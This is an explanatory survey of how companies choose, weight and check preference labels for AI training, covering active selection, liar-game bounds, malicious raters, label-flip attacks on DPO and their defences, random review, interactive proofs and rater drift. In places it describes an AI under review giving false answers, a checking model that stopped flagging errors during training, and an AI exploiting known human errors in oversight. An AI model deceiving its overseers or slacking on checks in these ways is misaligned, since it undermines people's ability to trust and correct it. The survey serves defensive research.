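*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting which comparisons to label. The researchers trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters, using DPO on responses from the current policy. Each dataset held 10,000 examples, and together they covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models and the GPT-5 family, which were also used to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version.

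Their active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO score. The second step is a quality-gap rule, although Oh and colleagues call the whole method uncertainty-based.

On harmlessness, with labels from GPT-5-mini, random pairs gave a higher win rate than active selection for all three models tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 85% and 66%. With labels from Skywork, a strong reward model, the two methods were within five percentage points of each other for every model. Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra computing might be worth its cost if it reduced the number of human labels needed, but it did not do so here.

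Active selection did help prevent some training runs from collapsing. When a weak reward model, DeBERTa, supplied the harmlessness labels, Gemma-2B's general ability fell by an average of 12 percentage points with random pairs and by less than half a point with active selection. The average comes from three runs that varied widely, so a few bad runs could account for most of the difference.

These collapses also show the risk of measuring success with the model that supplied the labels. In one example, Gemma-2B was trained on labels from the reward model Beaver until it gave an empty response to all 16 test prompts, yet its win rate according to Beaver was above 70%. Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulator for labels and evaluation, although the model in their examples still writes sensible answers.

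### A test with human labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used both simulated and human labels, but for robot control rather than language. In each query, the labeler picks the better of two short stretches of simulated movement. They trained small reward models with 60 chosen queries, after a warm-up of eight, and compared five ways of tracking the models' uncertainty.

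The simulated raters answered about 5% to 15% of queries wrongly. With these raters, choosing queries by information gain clearly beat random selection for three of the five methods, while the researchers' own method did about equally well either way. When the researchers instead chose queries by greatest uncertainty or by disagreement between sampled models, active selection no longer helped the two best methods.

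Active selection didn't beat random selection for any of the five methods when the labels came from crowdworkers, and none of the methods predicted those labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a model with a single set of scores can't represent. Lapses and persistent errors could have had the same effect. The simulated labels came from one consistent rater and the human labels from many people, so the experiment can't show whether active selection would help with one consistent person.

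Better reward models didn't lead to better robots either. In the simulations, policies trained with the different methods' reward models performed about equally well.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Responses or movements to choose from | Source of labels | Number of labels | Baseline | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current policy | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to 200,000 | Offline training | More than tenfold, including online training |
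| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 from different models | Language model | Up to 60,000 | Random pairs | Sixfold for DPO, a third fewer for reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from the current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 family | 10,000 | Random pairs, online | None consistent |
| Zhou and Biyik, simulated | Recorded robot movements | Simulated rater | 60 | Random pairs | Clear for three of five methods |
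| Zhou and Biyik, human | Recorded robot movements | Crowdworkers | 60 | Random pairs | None |

Some of the conflict between the two results comes from their different baselines. Oh and colleagues' random method already trains online, an advantage that Asghari and colleagues' offline baseline lacks. Both results could be right if online training accounts for most of the tenfold saving.

The spread in candidate quality probably explains much of the difference between the two DPO experiments. Suppose the scores of responses from 30 different models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The average gap is then 2.3 between a random pair and about 8.2 between the best and worst responses. If one policy writes all the responses and the standard deviation is only 0.3, a random pair differs by 0.34 on average, and the widest gap among sixteen responses averages about 1.1. A quality-gap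 rule then has a much narrower range of gaps to choose from, and even the widest is typically smaller than the gap between a random pair from the 30 models.

The source of the labels matters because most selection rules depend on a model of the rater. Asghari and colleagues' simulated rater fits that model perfectly. With real people, an information-gain rule may select many pairs that look informative only because raters misread the instructions or disagree about what they value. Random selection doesn't depend on a model of the rater, although the training that follows still does.

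The choice of comparisons should depend mostly on what the labels are for. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, every selection rule used the same prompts, responses and judge. Compared with random pairs, InfoMax gave slightly better reward models but much worse DPO results. InfoMax chose pairs for the information their labels would provide, while DPO needed examples of good and bad writing. In the example with responses A to D, a company that wants to know what its raters think should ask about C. A company that wants to train a policy on the difference between good and bad responses may do better with A and D, and probably doesn't need a person to label them.

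### Choosing whom to ask

The company can also choose which rater gets each query. A common model gives rater j a *reliability*, bⱼ, and sets the probability of preferring A to

1 / (1 + e^(−bⱼ × A's lead)).

A rater with b = 0 answers at random, and one with a high b almost always picks the response with the higher score. In D-optimal design, the information one answer gives about the size of the lead is bⱼ² × p(1 − p). The table compares a careless rater (b = 1) with a careful one (b = 3).

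| A's lead | Careless rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

For close pairs, one answer from the careful rater is more informative than five from the careless rater. When A leads by 3, the careless rater's answers are about 40 times as informative as the careful rater's, because the careful rater would choose A practically every time whether the lead was 3 or 5. The careless rater would choose A 95% of the time with a lead of 3 and 99% with a lead of 5, so the company could tell the two apart with enough answers. This matters only if the company needs to know the size of the lead. To find out which response is better, it should always ask the careful rater, unless the price is too high.

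The best rater depends on the pair being compared, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose both together. Many of these methods assume that a rater is equally reliable on every topic. One exception lets reliability vary with the type of prompt and uses D-optimal design to choose the prompt and rater together, so it might send medical questions to a doctor and coding questions to a programmer.

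The company has to estimate reliability from the answers, which creates a problem when raters want different things. In the earlier case where 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% prefer thorough ones, a model with a single set of scores will learn that short answers are better, and the 40% will seem to be making mistakes. If the model doesn't allow negative reliabilities, it will give these raters values close to zero, and a rule that selects informative raters will stop selecting them. The remaining raters will then agree almost perfectly. To avoid this, the company has to decide before it starts choosing raters whether to learn an average preference or the preferences of each group.

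## Answers chosen to mislead

Most of the wrong answers discussed so far came from chance, carelessness or honest misunderstanding, but some raters may want to mislead. A rater might try to steer a chatbot towards a product or a political view, and an AI system under review might give false answers because its training rewarded them. A *lie* is a wrong answer chosen by an opponent who knows the company's method and sees every earlier answer.

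### The Rényi–Ulam game

Alfréd Rényi in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam in 1976 independently proposed the standard model. One player thinks of a number from 1 to n, and the other has to find it with yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to k times, and the questioner must end up certain of the number however the first player answers. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number up to a million if one answer may be a lie. Andrzej Pelc proved that the answer is 25, five more than without lies. Osthus and Watkinson (2007) gave a simpler proof in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*.

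A counting argument explains why a lie costs so little. After q queries there are 2^q possible records of answers. For each number, the liar can produce a different record for every way of placing up to k lies among the q answers, and no record may fit two numbers. So the liar wins, as Spencer (2003), in *LIAR!*, states, whenever

n × (number of ways to place up to k lies among q answers) > 2^q.

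For the company's 1,024 responses and one lie, the left side is 1,024(q + 1), so 13 queries are too few. By Pelc's result, 14 are enough if the company may ask any yes-or-no question. The same count shows that at least 18 queries are needed for two lies, 21 for three and 27 for five.

In 1980 Rivest and colleagues showed that roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n queries, plus a term of order k log k, are enough, using only comparisons. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) explains how a similar search recovers from a lie. If the cut-off is 300 and the liar accepts response 512, the search moves to the upper half of the list. Every truthful answer from then on is a rejection, first of response 768, then of 640, 576, 544 and so on. If the cut-off were a random position above 512, five rejections in a row would have only a 1 in 32 chance. The algorithm therefore looks back at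 each answer after a short delay. If such a run has followed the answer, the algorithm repeats that question 2k + 1 times, takes the majority answer and restarts from there.

The delay for query number d is about log₂ d queries. A search takes about log₂ n queries, so each lie wastes about log₂ log₂ n of them. No method can do much better, because a questioner who knows the number can also tell which answers were lies. Specifying the positions of k lies among d answers takes about k log₂ d bits, which the answers must supply in addition to the bits that identify the number.

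Allowing for lies takes far more extra queries in a ranking than in a search. Only a direct comparison reveals the order of two neighbouring responses, and if the company asks for that comparison k times or fewer, all the answers may be lies. A ranking of 1,024 responses therefore needs at least k + 1 comparisons for each of the 1,023 neighbouring pairs. Each additional lie raises this minimum by 1,023, compared with three or four queries in a search.

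### A liar with a share of the answers

A fixed number of lies is a reasonable assumption for a short search, but in a long one the number of lies will probably grow with the number of queries. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) let the liar falsify up to a share r of the answers and found that the result depends on how this limit is applied.

| Limit on the liar | The company can find the cut-off if r is below |
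|---|---|
| At every moment, at most a share r of the answers so far are lies | 1/2 |
| At most a share r of all the answers are lies, in any order | 1/3 |
| The same, and the liar sees all the queries before answering any | 1/4 |

Below each threshold, a number of queries proportional to log n is enough. Above it, the liar can prevent the questioner from ever finding the answer on any long enough list. If errors are random, the search can succeed at any error rate below one half. At an error rate of one third, the capacity is 0.082 bits per answer, so 10 bits take about 122 queries.

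In the proof for one third, the company asks q queries and the liar may tell up to q/3 lies. The liar picks three positions and, for each one, counts the answers so far that would be lies if that position were the cut-off. A yes-or-no query has only two answers, so at least two of the three positions always have the same true answer. The liar gives that answer, which adds a lie to at most one count.

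At some point one position may use up its q/3 lies. If the other two have used x and y, the company has already made at least q/3 + x + y queries, so at most 2q/3 − x − y remain. The other two positions can still take (q/3 − x) + (q/3 − y) lies, which is the same number. Each remaining query adds a lie to at most one of them, and the liar chooses which, so both still fit the answers at the end and the company can't tell them apart.

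With six queries and two lies, the liar might keep positions 100, 500 and 900 alive like this:

| Query | Answer | Lies if the cut-off is 100 | Lies if it is 500 | Lies if it is 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Above 300?" | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Above 300?" | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Above 700?" | Yes | ruled out | 1 | 0 |
| "Above 700?" | No | ruled out | 1 | 1 |
| "Above 700?" | Yes | ruled out | 2 | 1 |
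| "Above 700?" | No | ruled out | 2 | 2 |

The argument assumes that q/3 is a whole number. Spencer and Winkler's theorem includes the rounding needed when it is not, and holds for every list of five or more positions.

A limit that applies at every moment is stricter because the liar can't save lies for later. If r is below one half, the first answer must be true, since half of one answer is not enough for a lie.

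The threshold falls to one quarter when the liar sees the whole batch in advance. For any one query, two randomly chosen positions have different correct answers at most about half the time, so some pair of positions differs on at most about half of the batch. The liar can answer half of those queries in favour of each position. Whichever of the two is the true position, at most about a quarter of the answers are then lies.

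### Comparisons one at a time and in a batch

These thresholds apply when the company can ask about any set of positions, but people can answer few such questions. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991) showed in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* that the threshold is still one third when every query is a comparison and the company chooses each one after seeing the previous answer.

Their simplest strategy works for r below one quarter. It keeps a range that it trusts, supported by one answer about each end. If the range is 257 to 512 and the rater rejects response 384, the cut-off seems to lie between 257 and 384. Before accepting this, the search asks about response 256 again. If the rater accepts 256, as before, the search moves to the smaller range. If the rater now rejects it, the two answers that supported the old range and the two new ones contradict one another. The search discards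 all four and returns to the range before. At least one of the four was a lie, so each lie costs the company at most four answers. The number of queries is

2(log₂ n + 1)/(1 − 4r),

which comes to 37 for 1,024 responses at r = 0.1 and 110 at r = 0.2.

A more careful version usually discards only three answers at a time and works for r below one third. It needs at most 8 log₂ n/(1 − 3r)² queries, which is 164 at r = 0.1 and 8,000 at r = 0.3.

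In a batch, comparisons are almost useless against a liar. Dhagat and colleagues proved that q of them succeed only if

n ≤ q/(2L + 1) + 1,

where L is the number of lies allowed, rq rounded down. The 1,024 responses have 1,023 useful comparisons, one between each pair of neighbours. If the company asks each of them ten times, it has 10,230 answers. The liar picks any one comparison, splits its ten answers evenly and answers everything else truthfully. Five lies, or 0.05% of the answers, leave the company unable to decide between two positions. Asking more often doesn't help when the lies grow in proportion. A liar with one answer in a thousand defeats every batch of comparisons on this list, whatever its size. The damage in this case is small, because the two positions are neighbours, but the theorem demands the exact cut-off.

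A company can't observe how many answers are lies, but it can limit them with quotas. If no rater answers more than a tenth of the queries and at most two raters are malicious, at most 20% of the answers are lies. Honest errors also count towards the limit on wrong answers, however. If the other raters err 30% of the time, about 44% of all answers will be wrong, well above one third. Even a limit that holds on average can be exceeded in a particular search. With random errors at p = 0.1, a search of 37 queries has more than the permitted three wrong answers about half the time. To use such a method against random errors, the company has to set the limit somewhat above the expected number of errors, as *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) does for searches in networks.

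### Controlling an answer or only its probability

The liar in these games decides exactly which answers are wrong. An opponent who can only make wrong answers more likely is much weaker, even if they know the method and every earlier answer.

Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give a clean version of this result. They assume that each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, given everything that happened before. They show that majority votes still work even if the probability changes from query to query, as long as it stays at or above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 63%, but the opponent lets some answers be right with probability 80%. If we cross out some of the right answers at random, so that each answer has exactly a 63% chance of being right and surviving, the surviving right answers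 behave like heads from a coin with a fixed 63% chance of heads. The ordinary calculation for a majority vote then applies. Putting the crossed-out answers back only adds right answers, so the real vote is at least as reliable.

Bisection can handle the same opponent, as long as the company assumes an error rate at least as high as the real one ever gets. It can therefore handle any share of wrong answers below one half if they occur at random.

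### One malicious rater in ten

Random assignment can turn a liar into an opponent of this weaker kind. Suppose one rater in ten is malicious and always answers wrongly, while honest raters err 30% of the time. For every query the company draws a new rater at random. The error rate is then at most

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37.

The capacity falls from 0.119 to 0.049 bits per answer, and the benchmark for the company's list rises from 84 queries to about 203. If the malicious raters only guessed, the error rate would be 0.32 and the benchmark about 105 queries. If one rater in five answered to mislead, the benchmark would be about 960 queries, and if more than two in seven did, wrong answers would outnumber right ones.

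The calculation fails if the company hands out the work in blocks. To save reading time, it might run an ordinary binary search and have one rater answer all the repetitions of each question, so that ten raters get one question each. The malicious rater still supplies one answer in ten, but decides one step of the search alone, and repeating the question has no effect. A lie at the last step moves the cut-off by one place, while a lie at the first makes a search for a cut-off of 300 end at 513. Bisection could recover from lies at the start, because honest answers follow, but not from a malicious rater who answers the last 20 of its 203 queries.

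The company has to draw a rater at random for every query, and it should do so after choosing the query. A marketplace where raters pick their own tasks breaks this condition, since a malicious rater can wait for the queries that matter. One person with many accounts can also raise the share of malicious raters without the company noticing. Honest raters also have to be right more often than not on each query, and this condition fails when most of them make the same mistake.

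Richtárik and Mahran note that their model also excludes error rates that approach one half as two options become nearly equal, which limits how well it fits human raters. Suppose all honest raters are like the rater whose chance of rejecting a response rises gradually around 300. They judge response 304 correctly only 55% of the time. If one rater in ten is malicious, the share of correct answers falls to 49.5%, and more votes make the wrong verdict look more certain. If the malicious raters accept everything, the point of 50% rejection moves from 300 to about 304. For raters whose score takes 100 places to rise by one, it moves by about 22 places. More queries will not remove this shift, but it is small compared with the error a malicious rater could cause by controlling a whole step.

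### Corrupted preference labels

When a company trains a language model on preferences, an opponent may have reversed some of the labels in the training data.

If the reversals are random, a simple correction exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Let ε be the probability that a label is reversed. The corrected loss for each pair is

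((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss on the true label. At ε = 0.3 the two weights are 1.75 and 0.75, and at ε = 0.5 the formula fails because the labels carry no information. The average doesn't apply when an opponent reverses the labels that matter most. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar weakness in much of this field, where some methods assume a noise model that may be unrealistic and others guard against the worst distribution of data.

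Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a guarantee against chosen reversals. They assume that the policy's scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Each labelled pair then pushes the weights in some direction during training. Reversing its label changes this push by

β × (features of the preferred response − features of the rejected one),

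which stays the same throughout training. The length of this vector is the most harm that one reversal can do at each step, and the company can calculate it for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false.

Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible harm. A softer version keeps them with lower weights. If the opponent reversed at most K of the N labels, the average push during training differs from the push on clean data by at most

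bias from removing pairs + K × (largest harm among the remaining pairs) / (N − K).

Yang and colleagues use this to bound how far the trained policy can end up from the one clean data would have produced. They assume that training stays within a bounded region and that K is a true upper limit. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, and the company throws away good data if it is too high.

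In the worst case, the bound that Yang and colleagues give on the average push is no better than the one for plain DPO. Without any defence, K reversals can change the average push by at most the sum of the K largest harms, divided by N. Yang and colleagues' general formula for the bias from removing pairs already contains this whole sum. Trimming helps when the removed pairs would have taught the model much the same as the rest, which can be checked only with data.

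In their main experiment they reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured the distance between each trained policy and the policy trained on clean labels. When they reversed the pairs where a reversal could do the most harm, the distance was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for Trim-K. This case is the most favourable to Trim-K, because it removes exactly those pairs. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, they added a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. The distance was then 0.118 for Trim-K with the penalty and 0.130 for the penalty alone. When the opponent could reverse fewer labels, the defences sometimes did more damage than the attack.

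### Raters who want a particular result

A rater can answer untruthfully without being malicious. Suppose three raters have cut-offs of 300, 400 and 800, and the company uses the average, 500. The strictest rater can pretend to have a cut-off of 1, which lowers the average to about 400, closer to the 300 this rater wants. The most lenient rater has an incentive to exaggerate upward.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows a gain of at most ε. For a single cut-off, the median is strategyproof. With true reports it is 400, and the strictest rater can change it only by reporting a number above 400, which moves it away from their own cut-off. However, the median does not reflect how far the other raters' cut-offs are from it. It would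 be 400 whether the most lenient rater's cut-off was 401 or 1,000.

Raters can exaggerate more subtly with preference labels. A rater who slightly prefers short answers might truthfully choose them 60% of the time. If the rater chooses them every time, the fitted model will show a much stronger preference for short answers, yet no single label will look wrong. A company that estimates its raters' reliability may even reward this behaviour, because a rater who never wavers looks very reliable and so gets more weight or more queries.

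A rater can also exploit an adaptive method's rule for selecting queries. If the rule favors topics that earlier answers left uncertain, a rater who knows this can create uncertainty on topics where they want more influence. The company can prevent this by fixing the batch of queries in advance, but it then loses the advantage that comparisons have against a liar when asked one at a time.

### Reviewing unflagged answers at random

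The company could have somebody check the answers, but a checker can also be careless or dishonest. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a design for AI systems in which one model answers and a second model flags answers as wrong. A judge, who may be a person, reviews every flagged answer and reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model has access to it. Every answer therefore has at least a probability ρ of being reviewed, however the second model behaves.

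The reviewed answers are not a fair sample. Say the second model flags 100 answers out of 1,000, and ρ is 5%. The judge sees the 100 flagged answers and about 45 of the others, and finds 60 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. A company that only counted errors would report that 63 of 145 answers, or 43%, were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues divide each error by its chance of review, so each of the 3 errors counts as 20. The estimate becomes 120 errors in 1,000, or 12%. This estimate is rough because one more or one fewer error among the 45 would change it by two percentage points. It also estimates how many answers the judge would call wrong, which may differ from how many are wrong.

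Random review exposes some errors but doesn't by itself discourage them. Ignoring accidental errors by the answering model, wrong answers stop paying only if

penalty × (chance that a wrong answer gets a penalty − chance that a right answer does) > gain from a wrong answer.

If the second model never flags anything and the judge condemns 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, then at ρ = 5% the difference in brackets is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.04, so the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain. If the second model instead flags half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, the difference is 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.525 × 0.1, which is negative, so no penalty, however large, will deter wrong answers.

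Bigger penalties also make a checker who needs a reward to check do so less often. In the equilibrium of Agarwal and colleagues' basic model, which has no random review, the share of wrong answers depends only on the checker's rewards and costs, so doubling the penalty for wrong answers leaves that share unchanged and halves how often the checker looks. They saw a version of this problem when they trained two models on coding tasks with fixed rewards. As correct solutions became common, the checking model stopped checking, and partway through training it declined to flag anything 99.7% of the time. Random review counters this because the company can penalise the checker for errors it missed. The same design could work for human raters and their reviewers if the judge is better than they are and they can't guess which items the judge will see.

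### Proofs with a fallible human checker

Sometimes the human asks the questions and the AI system may lie. In computer science, an *interactive proof* lets a weak verifier test a claim by a powerful and possibly dishonest prover, using challenges that the prover can't predict. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace this verifier with a person who makes mistakes.

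Their example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule written by a language model has any conflicts. The organizer lists all J requirements in advance, draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, the draw hits it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

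1 − c/J.

The organizer keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it by the reciprocal of this number after each pass. The organizer accepts the claim once the total reaches 1/δ and rejects it after one failed check. Zhang and colleagues proved that a false claim is then accepted with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything said before. The rounds don't have to be independent. The organizer may also follow up on suspicious entries, as long as every round that counts includes a random check with some fixed probability.

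A true claim must also pass every round, and one human error can make it fail. The table shows the effect at δ = 5%, assuming the model always gives adequate answers.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks carried out correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 1/10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
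| 1/2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |

By this arithmetic, random draws are a poor way to check a short list. An organizer who is right 99% of the time would do better to check each of ten requirements once, accepting a true claim at least 90% of the time and a false one at most 1% of the time. The protocol is much more useful when a false claim must fail a large share of the possible checks. For example, Freivalds' test for the product of two large tables of numbers detects a wrong product at least half the time and takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

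The value of c is the hardest assumption to defend, because it has to hold for any response the model gives, including one it has worded to confuse the reader. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so a value of c measured on cooperative responses may be too high for misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with a second language model as the verifier, so their simulations don't measure how reliable people would be. The claim also has to be either true or false, and there have to be checks with a known chance of exposing it if it is false. A claim about a double-booked speaker meets these conditions, but "response A is better than response B" usually doesn't.

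*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, assumes instead that the human is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from a known distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. An AI system that did know could build its argument on those questions, so the post looks for protocols in which an argument wins only if it survives errors on any share ε of them. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answers. A company can plant questions with known answers, but this measures ε only if people err as often on them as on the rest.

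## Judgments that change while the questions are being asked

At an error rate of 0.4, the company's list requires 344 answers, which take almost two hours at 20 seconds each. In that time a rater can get tired, get better at the task or change their mind. *Drift* is any change in the target or the error rate during questioning, and it takes four forms.

| Change | Example | Premise it breaks | Effect on the search |
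|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate rises | The rater gets tired | The company knows the error rate | Each answer counts for too much |
| The error rate falls | The rater gets used to the task | The company knows the error rate | Each answer counts for too little |
| The target moves | A news story makes the rater stricter | The target is fixed | Early answers describe an old cut-off |
| The questions move the target | A run of severe responses makes the next one look mild | The target is fixed, and each answer depends only on the current query | The result depends on the order of the questions |

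If a rater's error rate changes during questioning, the effect is the same as assuming the wrong rate at the start. Practice lowers the error rate, which only makes the search slower than necessary, but fatigue raises it, which can make the search miss the true cut-off. Assuming a high error rate from the start protects against fatigue unless the rater ends up answering at random, but it doesn't help if the cut-off itself changes.

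### Fifty answers to unlearn fifty answers

Suppose the company has narrowed the cut-off to 300 or 400, and the rater errs 30% of the time. Any response from 300 to 399 distinguishes the two candidates, since the rater should reject it if the cut-off is 300 and accept it if the cut-off is 400. Each answer shifts the odds towards one candidate by a factor of 7/3, or 1.22 bits. Because 70% of answers are right, the odds move towards the true cut-off by an average of 0.49 bits per answer. If the true cut-off is 300, then after 50 answers the odds favour it by about 24 bits, or some 20 million to one.

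If the rater's cut-off now switches to 400, the answers move the odds back at the same speed, so it takes about 50 more answers to return to even odds. For the first 36 or so, the posterior still gives the old cut-off a probability above 99%. The delay grows with the length of the stable period, so after 500 answers in favour of 300, the company would need about 500 more to return to even odds.

The answers give evidence of the change. If the cut-off were still 300, about 30% of them would contradict it, but now 70% do. Typically, ten of fourteen answers will contradict it, and a rater who hadn't changed would produce ten or more contradictions only about once in 600 times. The update can't use this evidence because it assumes that the cut-off stays fixed.

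A simple fix is to keep each candidate's probability at or above 1%. The odds then can't exceed 99 to 1, or 6.6 bits, and about 14 answers are enough to bring them back to even. Bayes' rule leads to nearly the same method if the company assumes a 1% chance that the rater switches before each question. The company then moves 1% of each candidate's probability to the other before each question, so neither starts below 1%.

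The floor limits how certain the search can become, so a search set to stop at 99.9% certainty will never stop. Even if the rater's judgment never changes, a run of errors will sometimes reverse the posterior, and the wrong candidate will be ahead about 0.6% of the time, however many answers come in. Without the floor, that risk shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate.

The company cannot give each of the 1,024 positions on the full list a floor of 1% probability, but it can spread 1% evenly over all of them. If the cut-off then moves from 300 to 700, about 15 answers to "above 300?" make the positions above 300, taken together, as probable as the old cut-off. The floor shortens this stage, but the company still has to search those 724 positions, which takes another 80 answers by the capacity benchmark.

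### Windows, forgetting factors and change detection

The company can also limit the influence of old answers directly. A *window* uses only the latest answers. A *forgetting factor* multiplies the accumulated evidence by a number slightly below one before each update, so old answers fade gradually. *Change detection* keeps all the evidence until a test suggests that the judgment has changed. For example, a counter goes up by one when an answer contradicts the leading candidate and down by one when it agrees, but never below zero. When the counter reaches six, the company starts again.

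The table compares the methods for the two candidates at p = 0.3, with settings that give about the same recovery time.

| Method | Answers until even odds or alarm | Typical odds before the switch | Mistakes if the rater never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 1% | 14 | At most 99 to 1 | Wrong candidate ahead 0.6% of the time |
| Window of 28 answers | 14 | 13,000 to 1 | Wrong candidate ahead about 1% of the time |
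| Forgetting factor of 0.95 | 14 | 900 to 1 | Wrong candidate ahead about 0.5% of the time |
| Alarm at six | 13 | No limit | A false alarm every 690 answers or so |

The two methods handle a sudden switch about equally well. With change detection, though, certainty can keep growing between alarms, and the company learns that something has happened. Raising the alarm level from six to ten makes false alarms about 30 times rarer, at one in 21,000 answers, but a true alarm then takes 23 answers instead of 13.

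Alarms are less useful when the cut-off drifts gradually. For the rater whose chance of rejecting a response rises gradually around 300, suppose the cut-off moves by 0.1 places per answer, or 100 places in 1,000 answers. An estimate from a window of the last W answers near the cut-off has a standard error of 40/√W places and lags behind the true cut-off by about 0.05W places, so lengthening the window reduces the noise but increases the lag. The typical error is smallest, at 6 places, with a window of about 68 answers. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long and the error half as large. The company therefore needs some idea of how fast its raters drift before it can choose a window.

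### How much people change within a session

Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, studied the effect of assuming that a person's behaviour stays constant while their perception is measured. They simulated observers whose behaviour varied, as people's does with learning, fatigue and wandering attention. The confidence intervals for the curves fitted to these observers' responses could be too narrow, and collecting more trials did not correct them.

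Collecting more trials doesn't make the intervals more reliable, because neighbouring answers tend to come from the same period of good or bad performance and so aren't independent. Suppose 100 answers carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all 100 were independent is too narrow by a factor of √2, and a supposed 95% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. The factor is the same if 1,000 answers carry as much information as 500 independent ones. Fründ and colleagues offer a simple correction that widens the intervals and works almost regardless of the number of trials and the kind of change.

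Unlike slow drift, variation that is independent from trial to trial mostly averages out. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* describes a simulation in which each person's true value varied across trials as much as true values varied between people, yet the intervals were barely worse.

Drift can also make a decisive person look hesitant. Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015), in *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, simulated people detecting weak electrical pulses during a ten-minute session in which the threshold rose. Fitting the answers with a steady threshold gave the correct average level but made the curve too flat. Allowing the threshold to change linearly with time corrected the curve only when the drift was linear. A moving window of 25 answers worked for every kind of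 drift they tried.

They also reanalysed the answers of two volunteers, chosen because their thresholds had drifted. For one, the steady fit gave a threshold of 0.56 milliamperes, while the linear fit gave one that rose from 0.09 to 0.95. The window gave a curve almost ten times as steep as the steady fit did. A company that ignored such drift would wrongly conclude that its rater wavers over a wide range of responses, when the rater has a sharp cut-off that moves.

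There is good evidence that the judgments of people who label data change as they work, but the causes are harder to establish. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. Two of the three also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, a possible sign of inattention. Speed doesn't explain the fall, since they sped up most early on, when agreement was still high.

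The best predictor of agreement was the time between the three people's answers. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. However, the gaps grew from less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of a long campaign. Falling agreement also can't show whether people made more errors or their standards diverged. If all three people's standards had changed in the same way, agreement would not have fallen.

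Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, studied people sorting small photographs into ten categories. They found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. The researchers selected these nine for their decline, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. This looks like fatigue, but greater caution would also lead radiologists to clear fewer healthy cases. The share of cancers they caught would help distinguish the two explanations.

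### When the questions move the standard

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for an object, such as a forbidden item in luggage. When the object was rare, people were much more reluctant to report it than when it appeared in about half the images. In the company's terms, their cut-off shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. They did not reliably get better or worse at telling images with the object from images without it.

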